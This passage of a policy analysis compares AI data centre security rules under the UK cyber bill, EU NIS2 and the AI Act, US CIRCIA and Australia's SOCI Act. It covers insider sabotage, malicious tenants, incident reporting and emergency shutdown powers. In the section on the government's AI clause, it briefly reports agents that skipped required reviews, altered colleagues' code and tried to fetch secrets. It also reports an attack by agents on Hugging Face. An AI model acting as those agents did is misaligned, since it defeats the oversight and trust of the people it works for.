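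Government amendments in the Lords address a different kind of insider, the supplier with links to a hostile state. They would let the Secretary of State restrict a company's use of another company's goods or services if this was necessary and proportionate to address a national security risk. An operator might have to remove a cooling controller or end a remote maintenance contract. The minister would first have to consult the operator and the supplier where practicable, but could skip this for reasons of national security and order both to keep the direction secret. Ministers could also set up a scheme that required companies to refer certain purchases for approval before signing. Lord Holmes, who proposed 48 amendments of his own, describes this as a parallel regime for high-risk vendors. It could help reduce supply-chain risks but would not address sabotage by a resentful employee.

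### Attacks on the facility or other tenants under the Bill

If a tenant's power swings trip the supply to a shared building, the operator must report the outage just as it would a cooling failure. A break-in by one tenant into another's systems is usually the compute provider's responsibility. Business Quarter notes that the new reporting duty covers significant incidents that affect the security of systems, even if they cause no immediate disruption. The duty could therefore apply when a tenant escapes from a container and gains control of the host, even if every other tenant's jobs keep running.

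One attack can lead to two incomplete reports to different regulators. A landlord may tell Ofcom about strange power readings while its tenant, a cloud company, tells the Information Commission that a customer has broken out of a container. The NCSC would receive both reports, so it is the body most likely to connect them, provided its staff look for such links.

The reporting deadline also starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and an operator with poor monitoring may never notice a very fast power swing or a memory attack. A careful operator could therefore file more reports than a careless one. The duty to manage risk best addresses this problem, because Ofcom could treat inadequate monitoring as a breach in itself.

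### When only outsiders suffer

The hardest scenario for the Bill is a tenant who uses rented chips to attack a hospital. The data centre is working normally, and the duty to manage risk concerns the regulated company's own systems. On an ordinary reading, neither the operator nor the compute provider would have to do anything beforehand to prevent the attack.

It is less certain whether the company would have to report the attack on the hospital. The hospital's computers are network and information systems, so the attack is an "incident" if the definition covers anybody's systems. A regulator could add that an attack on a hospital has a significant impact. The company would answer that the reporting duty exists to protect the service it provides, which the attack did not disrupt. That answer fits the existing law better, because companies must currently report significant effects on the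 continuity of their own service. The Bill's broader wording leaves some doubt, which Ofcom could settle in its guidance.

The separate rules for cloud services make the compute provider responsible as well as the building's operator, and the provider is much better placed to notice the attack and suspend the account. But these rules, too, concern the security of the provider's systems, and they contain no general duty to check who customers are or what they want the computing for.

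A stolen account is different because someone with no right to the service has got into it, so the provider, or at least its customer, has had a security failure. A criminal who hijacks an account may therefore trigger a report, while one who rents the same machines under a real name may not, even though the hospital would suffer equally in both cases.

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Ludford that could help a little. It would explicitly require digital service providers to manage security risks "arising from fraud", which might include risks from customers who give false identities. The provider could still argue that a fraudulent customer who paid the bill and did not interfere with its systems posed no risk to their security.

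The government's *Summary of the Bill* describes the Bill's purpose as protecting the services the public relies on. A hospital or power company has its own duty to resist attacks, wherever they come from. This places the whole burden on the victims, even though one compute provider could sometimes stop an attack on all of them by closing a single account.

The duty to tell customers wouldn't help the hospital either, because it isn't the provider's customer. If the provider did report the attack, the NCSC could warn the hospital. A minister might also direct a provider to act, but only when national security was at stake. Defrauding pensioners with eight rented GPUs would probably never meet that test.

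Parliament could close much of this gap by adding a short duty for compute providers to check customers above a set size, keep a contact point open at all hours for reports of abuse, and tell the NCSC about serious attacks from their machines. This duty would fit better in the cloud rules than in the data centre rules, because an operator that only rents out space usually can't see what its tenants' customers are doing.

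The electricity grid also falls outside a data centre's duty. The Bill covers companies that control at least 300 MW of electricity demand, but Hunton describes these as managers of smart appliances. An AI data centre that could suddenly cut its demand by 300 MW would instead have the ordinary duty to protect its own service, which gives it a reason to avoid losing power but not necessarily to avoid disrupting other users' supply.

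### The Lords' proposals on size, AI services and incidents

Baroness Kidron's amendment would let Ofcom regulate a data centre, whatever its capacity in megawatts, if an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Ofcom would consider in particular who the customers were and how closely the site was connected to essential services.

This addresses a weakness in the Bill. The Bill would not cover a 0.8 MW site, even if it ran the model that sorts urgent scans for several hospitals. It would impose the full set of duties on a 60 MW site that only trained models, although few people would notice if that site stopped for a week. Kidron's test would bring in the small site but would not reduce the large site's duties.

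The government's fixed threshold spares small operators and gives companies certainty, because an engineer can measure IT load. If regulation depended on a judgement about "significant impact", a company that had budgeted for none could unexpectedly face costs that DSIT estimates at £191,000 a year. But Ofcom would have only about 42 known sites below 1 MW to assess, which seems manageable. Mondaq's later briefing, written after the Lords had begun debating AI, still gives the thresholds as 1 and 10 MW, which suggests that the government had not accepted the change by then.

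Kidron also proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services, alongside search engines. She said this was to find out whether the Bill already covered large language models and chatbots. The change would help with silent corruption, because a developer would have to protect its model and report serious tampering even if it rented all its machines. But the phrase is very broad. It could cover a shop with a chatbot on its website, where an outage would harm almost nobody.

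Small companies are exempt from the rules for digital services. Another of Kidron's amendments would remove this exemption from a small provider if the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute found that its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. This matters for compute providers, which can rent out a great deal of hardware with very few staff.

Her most ambitious amendment would have required regulated AI services to prove that they couldn't cross certain "red lines", such as carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute would have had to approve each service before its release in the UK. A developer can test for dangerous abilities but can't easily prove that a service has none. The approvals would also have been a lot of work for the institute, which has just over 100 technical staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence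 Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026).

Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to narrow the Bill. She would have changed the general definition of an incident from events "capable of having" an adverse effect to events "likely to have" one. She would also have removed events that "could have had" a significant impact from the definition of a data centre incident. Companies would then have had no duty to report near misses.

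Suppose a tenant's power swings nearly trip a building's supply, but the operator reduces the load in time. The operator would probably have to report this under the wording that Neville-Jones wanted to change, since the swings could have caused a serious outage, but probably not under her wording.

Her concern is reasonable because lawyers tend to advise companies to report anything doubtful. On DSIT's figures, data centre operators would file roughly 1,000 reports a year in total. If the regulator spent its whole budget for supervising these operators on reading the reports, it would have £88 for each one. It could easily overlook the important reports among many about trivial near misses.

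Near misses are also the best available evidence about threats that have rarely caused public harm, so they are worth reporting. A better compromise might be to require immediate reports of serious incidents and a quarterly summary of near misses.

The government seems to have moved away from Neville-Jones's position. In early September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had broadened the reporting test by widening the data companies must consider. In October the government announced it would also look at how companies could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

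### The government's AI clause

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats, including AI agents that act beyond their instructions. A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry.

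*Cyber security*, an opinion article by Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, describes the clause's central test. The government may gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. This test suits the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but is much less suited to deliberate sabotage and malicious rental.

| Who directs the agent | What the agent does | Would the clause apply? |
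|---|---|---|
| An employee with authority over it | Deletes a rival team's checkpoints | Probably not, because it obeys its user |
| An outsider who has hijacked it | Corrupts its owner's training data | Probably, because the owner has lost control |
| Nobody | Deletes data as a step towards its goal | Yes, if the deletion causes an incident |
| A malicious tenant | Attacks a bank | Probably not, because the tenant has full control |

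The last case could be the most harmful, but the test excludes it because the criminal's agents work as they were intended to. If ministers want to learn from AI attacks in general, they should ask what part an AI system played in the incident as well as whether its user lost control.

Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". He reports that his company's agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one tried to fetch secrets from a live system before the company's defences stopped it. He also says that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company has a commercial interest in closer monitoring of agents, but the minister's hesitation suggests that the test needs a clearer definition.

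Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. This is compatible with Telecompaper's milder description, since a clause with a narrow purpose can grant wide powers. Later regulations will determine how wide they are in practice. Some foreign reach seems unavoidable if British hospitals use models that run abroad, although a British regulator would struggle to inspect a data centre in Texas if its owner refused.

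The same package limits international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This protects sensitive reports about weaknesses in British sites. It could also hinder an investigation into a front company that rents chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, because the limit excludes all three countries.

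### A power to shut data centres down

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would have allowed the government to make regulations giving ministers the power to order a data centre, or a widely used AI system, to shut down in an emergency.

The trigger has three parts. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- one or more relevant network and information systems have suffered a security or operational compromise
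- an AI system, running in data centres or deployed on a substantial scale, caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The AI system may act "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the power would cover a tenant who deliberately used AI to attack the electricity grid. The government's own clause seems not to cover that case. The power wouldn't cover an equally damaging attack that used rented machines but no AI.

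The safeguards mostly apply after the shutdown. Within seven days, the Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. A tenant with a 10,000-chip cluster in the building could lose $4.2 million of computing in that time. The operator would receive written reasons and information about its right to go to the High Court, though the August text attaches this safeguard to the subsection on criminal penalties, presumably by mistake. Before restarting, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

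The regulations would also require operators and AI companies to have equipment for carrying out an order and secure channels for receiving one, and to hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

The best argument for the power is that an operator may be unable or unwilling to act quickly enough. An operator that switches off its tenants risks being sued, so it may hesitate while an attack spreads. A legal order would remove much of that fear. A developer can also fail to notice what its own systems are doing, as in the Hugging Face attack, when about 1,200 agents exchanged messages for several days. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That makes an emergency more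 plausible, but it is not evidence that the attacks came from British data centres or that closing one would have stopped them.

The government rejected the amendment, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is a good objection to relying on the power against a widely used model. The government believes the UK depends almost entirely on overseas data centres for its AI, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). An order to British sites would leave most of the machines running, and hospitals that used the British ones might lose a service they needed. The objection is much weaker when the power would be used to stop an attack from one known building in Slough. Howse reports that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, so they appear to accept that some power of this kind might be useful.

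A shutdown system could also become a target. An insider who could send a convincing order, or an outsider who had broken into the secure channel, might halt many sites at once without tampering with any pumps. Legal 500's figures imply that UK data centres have a total capacity of about 2 GW, so a false order to every site could remove up to that much demand from the grid. That is roughly ten times the power swing that set off the Florida oscillation in 2019.

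An attacker might also cause a shutdown without a false order. A malicious tenant in a shared building could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and wait for the minister to close the data centre, which would shut down all the other tenants too. The amendment makes this more likely because it refers to whole data centres and widely used AI systems and does not mention cutting off a single tenant.

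These dangers are more a reason to design the power carefully than to reject it. The order should go to trained staff at the site, who would confirm it through a separate channel, and two people should have to approve the shutdown. Staff should first suspend only the tenant responsible, in the stages described earlier, and close the whole site only if that fails. Most importantly, the government should not have a remote switch. The amendment doesn't require one, but it would allow regulations that let officials turn systems off themselves if they suspected an operator of breaking the rules on preparation.

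### The Data Centre Covenant

On 28 October 2026 the government also gave data centres an incentive to improve security. The Data Centre Covenant sets out five tests, on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and suppliers, and security. According to Legal 500, the government encourages all data centres to meet them, but a "strategic" data centre must do so to qualify for extra government support.

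The security test goes beyond the legal minimum and includes cyber standards "above baseline", sharing information with the government and the NCSC, and secure computing for the health service and other public bodies. In return, a new group of ministers would help strategic sites reach the front of the queue for grid power and, in exceptional cases, generate temporary power on site.

This could be worth far more to an operator than the cost of the security. The measure in the earlier example cost £800,000 a year more than it was worth to the operator. A 10,000-chip cluster earns about £460,000 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour. If a tenth of that is profit, opening a year earlier would bring in about £17 million, enough to cover that shortfall for more than 20 years. Gaining a year is plausible. Microsoft reportedly withdrew from a planned site at Loughton in Essex after the developer heard that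 enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

The Covenant could therefore achieve what the Bill doesn't. If the government made customer identity checks and a fast response to abuse part of the security test, it could reduce the danger to outsiders without waiting for another Act. Operators would also have less reason to lobby against these requirements, since they would be choosing them in exchange for something they wanted.

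Offering grid connections in return for security promises has limits as a substitute for law. It gives little incentive to sites that already have all the power they need, some of which may have old equipment and poor security. A data centre also receives the reward early but bears the security costs for decades. Once it is connected, the government can hardly disconnect it for cancelling a training drill. To keep its influence, the government would need to write the security promises into a contract with regular inspections and penalties.

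Important parts of the offer are unsettled, including what "strategic" means. Nor can anyone judge whether a site is above the legal baseline until the Bill and its guidance set that baseline.

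## Critical-infrastructure rules in the EU, the United States and Australia

The UK Bill mainly uses electrical capacity to decide which data centres to regulate. The EU instead looks at what service a company sells, the United States at the company's sector and size, and Australia at whose data the site holds. The choice of test matters a lot for a site that only trains AI models, because it may draw hundreds of megawatts but have no customers and hold nobody else's data.

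### Which companies the EU covers

The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cyber security duties, mostly for medium-sized and large companies in important sectors, and each member state must write them into its own law. Under the directive, a company provides a "data centre service" if it offers buildings for housing and running IT equipment, with power and cooling. It provides a "cloud computing service" if it gives customers on-demand remote access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with their needs. A landlord that leases out data halls is therefore a data centre provider, and a company that rents out GPUs by the hour is a cloud provider.

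The Directive excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that trained its models in its own 50 MW data centre would have no duties under the Directive's data centre rules, but the UK Bill would cover the site.

A developer that sells access to its models over the internet could become a cloud provider under NIS2, which treats software as a service as a form of cloud computing. NIS2 regulates companies rather than buildings, so the developer might then have to protect its training cluster as well. A cluster rented whole to one customer for ten years fits the definition of cloud computing less well, because it is hardly a shared pool. Its landlord would probably still count as a data centre provider.

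The EU has a separate directive on the resilience of critical services, but most of its duties don't apply to digital infrastructure. NIS2 covers the physical security of digital infrastructure providers instead, so a provider has to consider risks such as a sabotaged pump and a stolen password under the same law.

Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that cloud and data centre providers answer to the authority in the country of their main establishment. A company based in Ireland would deal with the Irish regulator after a cooling failure in Spain. The company avoids dealing with a regulator in every country, but the responsible inspectors could be far from the equipment.

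### Staff vetting, access and incidents

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns NIS2's general duties into detailed requirements for cloud and data centre providers, among others. Its preamble lists sabotage and insider threat among the physical dangers that providers may face, and warns that employees could misuse their access rights to cause damage.

Providers should check the backgrounds of their employees and, where applicable, of their direct suppliers and service providers. A check may cover a person's criminal record or previous jobs, and should suit the work the person will do. A technician with access to the chillers would presumably need a fuller check than a receptionist. Providers also need a disciplinary process for staff who break the security rules.

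Other measures would make sabotage harder for someone who had passed these checks. A supplier's remote connection should open only on request and for a set time, such as the length of a maintenance job. Providers should separate conflicting duties so that one engineer can't write a change, approve it and erase the record. Very small companies may use closer supervision or more logging instead.

Some of the requirements apply only where they are appropriate or feasible, but a provider that leaves one out must record its reasons. An inspector can then examine those reasons after an incident, but a careless company also has an incentive to produce plausible paperwork, the problem Holland described to the UK committee.

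All these duties fall on the provider. If a developer rents its machines from a provider and doesn't sell access to a model, neither NIS2 nor the Regulation seems to require it to vet the engineers who edit its training code. The UK Bill has the same gap.

EU law defines an incident broadly, as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services (*Article 8 Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers*, Springlex's online copy of part of the Regulation, 2024). Secretly altering a model's weights would clearly count, provided the company responsible for them is regulated.

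Companies must report only significant incidents. Under one test, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, an incident is significant if it caused or could cause the company a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples earns $25,000 an hour. At $1.15 to the euro, its provider would reach €500,000 after losing 23 hours' rent.

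This test counts only the regulated company's own loss. If one of the provider's administrators corrupts a tenant's model and nobody notices for 14 days, the tenant could lose $8.4 million of computing while the provider continues to collect rent. The incident would then have to qualify under one of the Regulation's other tests. However, the words "could cause" cover some near misses, including power swings that almost trip a building's supply.

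Under NIS2, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report within a month after that. For the most important companies, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Act and the developer's own duty

The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap NIS2 leaves around training. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must provide adequate cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer has these duties whether it owns or rents the data centre.

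A frontier developer would therefore find it hard to argue that an engineer's tampering with its model was outside the regulator's remit. Protecting a rented building is harder, because the developer can't inspect the chillers or vet the landlord's technicians, and would have to secure those checks through the lease. Article 55 also doesn't say whether "adequate" protection means two-person approval, offline checkpoints or something else.

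Article 55 imposes no duties on a compute provider whose customers all train modest models, however much hardware it rents out. That provider's duties come from NIS2.

### Changes proposed in 2026

The European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 on 20 January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Commission's summary, *Directive Proposal for simplification measures and alignment with the Cybersecurity Act* (2026), describes clearer rules on which country supervises a company, simpler collection of data on ransomware, and a larger role for the EU's cyber security agency in cross-border supervision.

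None of this would bring in-house training sites under the data centre rules. heise's *Cybersecurity* notes that the Commission proposed no changes for cloud and data centre services. BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), an unofficial tracker, listed the proposal as still at first reading in the European Parliament, with its last activity on 9 June. Member states would have a year after adoption to change their laws, according to Freshfields' *EU cybersecurity package*, so companies are unlikely to see much difference before 2028.

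A companion proposal on supply chains could do more to prevent sabotage. Freshfields reports that it would let the Commission order companies to disable remote access to key assets, or restrict them from outsourcing operational control. A data centre might then have to end a foreign supplier's remote management of its cooling. Like the vendor powers in the UK Bill, this would do little to stop sabotage by a resentful employee.

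### Whether the US should designate AI as critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but neither AI nor data centres has a sector of its own. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres, working with the industry or leading the response to an attack. This may be overstated, since information technology is one of the 16 sectors and many cloud companies plausibly belong to it.

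In August 2026 *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on the President to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include makers of specialised chips, as well as organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would therefore clearly cover a site that only trains models.

The group uses four tests that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed for choosing new sectors:

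- The sector's assets must perform common functions for the economy, government or society.
- Disruption must be debilitating for national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions must be inadequate to manage the risks.
- The sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

For the second test, the group relies heavily on evidence of how widely people use AI. AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 150% in the year to August 2023, to $675 million, and 64% of federal employees in a 2024 survey used AI at least several times a week. But an official who uses a chatbot every day may be able to manage without it for a week, so heavy use doesn't establish dependence.

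The group's better argument is that many other products rely on a small number of models. If an insider corrupted one of them, the flaw could spread to every hospital, bank and agency that had built software on it. Because this argument is about integrity, it applies to training sites as well as serving sites. It is also a reason to concentrate on a few leading developers rather than the whole proposed sector.

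Past decisions count against the proposal. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to designate space systems or the bioeconomy as critical-infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no regulator equal to its risks and faces distinctive threats, such as poisoned training data. This answers the bioeconomy precedent better than the space one. The officials' objection to a space sector seems to apply at least as strongly to AI, which the group itself describes as interwoven with public and private services.

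### Who would lead, and what designation would compel

The proposal includes a lead agency for AI, known as a sector risk management agency, but the published report doesn't name one. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* says the report names CISA. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report with Terrence Kelly, did tell CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors and its ability to coordinate across government.

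Getting other departments to agree could be difficult. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expected a turf war, and that the effort to designate space had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner". The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken more prominent roles in AI policy under the Trump administration, so each has some claim to oversee the sector. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually, but warned that the existing 16 sectors vary greatly in how they function, so adding another wouldn't guarantee good coordination.

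ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use it to add the few developers and compute providers whose failure would do the most harm without first defining the "AI sector", which may be quicker.

Designation would mostly give companies help. CyberScoop lists incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often provided free. A lead agency could also write security standards with the industry and identify the most important companies. But designation alone would not force a data centre to vet its technicians, require two people to approve a deletion or check who its tenants are. Americans for Responsible Innovation implicitly accepts this, because it separately asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines. It also wants a CISA task force to audit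 the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and help develop enforceable standards. The audit is the part of the proposal most relevant to insiders, and Congress could order it without designation.

The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, according to CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"*, but Parliament has not yet passed the Bill that would give data centres cyber security duties.

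Some supporters of designation don't want it to bring detailed rules. In an opinion article for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the data security company Rubrik argues that designation should unlock resources and set expectations for recovery, because rigid checklists soon become obsolete. Rubrik has a commercial interest in recovery, but the point is fair for a technology that changes this quickly. A test of whether a developer can restore a clean checkpoint would probably stay useful for longer than a list of approved products.

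Congress has so far been cautious. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft published in June, includes a section whose heading describes a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software. A report might supply some of the missing evidence about sabotage, but it would not impose any duties on data centres. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, is voluntary.

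### American incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) may soon impose a broad reporting duty in the United States. Companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

CIRCIA's incident-reporting duty isn't yet in force. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and was still collecting views at public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It missed its September target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review, in *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), expects it to take effect in early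 2027.

CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A company in one of the 16 sectors would generally have to report unless it was a small business, and some small businesses would have to report too. These criteria contain no exception for in-house data centres. A large developer in the information technology sector would be covered whether it owned or rented its training site. CIRCIA could therefore cover an engineer's sabotage of a rented training run, which NIS2 and the UK Bill do not always cover.

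It is less certain that an AI developer belongs to that sector. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that CISA relied on sector descriptions in older planning documents, many of them from 2015 and none written with regulation in mind. CISA could settle the matter by mentioning AI developers and compute providers in the final rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that designation would make the AI sector subject to CIRCIA, but the CIRCIA rule might not automatically cover a new seventeenth sector. National Law Review describes the rule as applying to the 16 sectors in an earlier presidential directive. Designation would also add little to the reporting duties of the large AI companies if they already count as information technology companies.

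The proposed US definition of an incident requires an event that "actually jeopardizes" a system or its information "without lawful authority". Insider sabotage should qualify, since permission to log in doesn't include permission to destroy. A saboteur whose job included deleting old checkpoints might dispute this, but the company has to report the incident without settling that dispute first. The word "actually" seems to exclude near misses, so an American provider could choose not to report a near miss, such as a power swing, that a European provider might have to report.

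CIRCIA also does not require companies to protect their systems. A company would report a sabotaged cluster to the government afterwards, and CISA could then warn other companies. If a company did not report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and, if that failed, ask the Justice Department to take the company to court.

### Australia's test of whose data a site holds

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) defines a critical data storage or processing asset by its customers. A commercial site can qualify if it serves a government body or handles "business critical data" for the owner of another critical asset, such as a major hospital. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run the asset.

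A provider may not know what its customers store, so the Act requires the customers to tell it. CISC's *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*, guidance from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, says this duty applies to every class of critical asset. According to the statutory text in the Cyber Policy Portal, the customer must take reasonable steps to tell the provider as soon as practicable. A customer that doesn't can incur a civil penalty of 50 penalty units, the measure Australian law uses to set fines. The arrangement is sensible because compute providers usually can't look inside their tenants' work, but a provider could be unaware of its own legal position if a customer such as a hospital forgets to notify it.

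A developer that trains its own models on public web pages in its own 60 MW building seems to fall outside the definition, because it provides no service to a government or a hospital and holds none of their data. Renting the building from a compute provider wouldn't change this if the developer were the only tenant. A much smaller site would probably be covered if it ran a model that read scans for a large hospital, because it would be processing patients' records on the hospital's behalf.

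The Act also covers some training. If a bank paid a provider to fine-tune a model on the records of 100,000 customers, the provider would be processing business critical data. But the Act excludes training that doesn't use anyone else's business critical data, which probably accounts for much of the work at the largest sites.

This is reasonable for a duty to keep running, but it leaves those sites with no duty under the Act to protect their models' integrity or avoid shocks to the grid. In its advice to the sector, the government's CISC discusses the loss of a data centre's power in terms of its critical downstream customers, and a training site may not have any until its model is finished.

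Amendments have widened the Act without solving this problem. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Brace yourself for the proposed SOCI reforms* describes a plan to treat a storage system as part of a critical asset if it held business critical data and its weaknesses could affect the asset. That change is now law, but according to Pinsent Masons it did not change the definition of a critical data storage or processing asset. A hospital's own AI servers may now be regulated as part of the hospital, but a developer's training cluster is still not covered.

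Owners of covered sites have fairly broad duties. They must maintain a risk management programme that addresses cyber, supply-chain, physical and personnel hazards, including malicious employees or contractors. This approach is well suited to addressing insider sabotage, because the company has to consider the chiller technician and the scheduler's administrator in one document. Companies must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on the asset, and within 72 hours if the impact is less serious.

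The government can also declare the most important assets "systems of national significance" and impose enhanced cyber security obligations on them. It may require an incident response plan, exercises, a search for vulnerabilities or information about the system's operation. The exercises would test recovery in practice, which certificates don't. However, the government can declare only assets that are already critical to be nationally significant, so it can't impose these obligations on a training site that falls outside the definition.

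### Malicious tenants under the three regimes

The three regimes protect a facility from its tenants better than they protect outsiders from those tenants. If one tenant breaks into another's files, the break-in counts as an incident for a European provider and probably would for an American one under CIRCIA. An Australian provider has to manage the risk of such a break-in if its site is a critical asset.

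Suppose instead that Northlake, the imaginary customer from earlier, rents 2,000 GPUs and uses them to break into a bank. A provider in Frankfurt would have the best chance of noticing. The EU's Implementing Regulation defines a "user" as any person or company with access to the provider's systems, so its access rules can apply to tenants as well as staff. Under the regulation, providers should also be able to detect network attacks from unusual inbound and outbound traffic, and Northlake's attack would show up in the outbound traffic.

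Even so, the Regulation is meant to protect the provider's own systems. It doesn't appear to require the Frankfurt provider to find out who owns Northlake or what it wants the GPUs for. The provider may not have to report the attack either, since it has lost no money. If the victim were a hospital, a regulator could point to the Regulation's separate test for incidents that could cause a death. The provider would reply that the incident happened in the hospital's systems, not its own.

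In Virginia, the bank would have to report the break-in under CIRCIA, but the provider probably wouldn't have to, because nothing had jeopardised its machines. CISA might still find the source by comparing reports from several victims, and it updated its voluntary reporting form in November 2026 partly to make such links easier to spot. US export controls require some checks on cloud customers, but those concern American chips abroad and wouldn't apply to Northlake in Virginia.

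In Sydney, the provider's risk programme would cover threats to its own asset, which Northlake's attack does not harm. If Northlake were the site's main customer, the site might not be a critical asset. A duty to know large customers and respond quickly to complaints of abuse would therefore be new in all three places.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Insider duties | Tenant duties | Reporting deadline | Enforcement |
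|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 and its Implementing Regulation | Data centre and cloud providers, mostly medium-sized and large; not in-house data centres | Background checks, access controls, separation of duties | Access controls and traffic monitoring; no general identity check | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, usually a further month for a final report | National regulators; fines of €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more, for the most important companies |
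| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | None specific | Without undue delay | European Commission; fines |
| United States: CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Generally, companies in 16 sectors that aren't small businesses; final criteria unsettled | Reporting only | Reporting of harm to the company's own systems | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | Subpoenas and civil court action |
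| Australia: SOCI Act | Sites that serve governments or handle business critical data for other critical assets | Risk programme that covers personnel hazards | Management of risks to the asset; no general identity check | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one | Civil penalties |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner; cloud providers under separate rules | Appropriate and proportionate measures | Management of risks to the provider's own systems; no general identity check | 24 hours for a first notification, 72 hours for a fuller report | Ofcom and the Information Commission; financial penalties |
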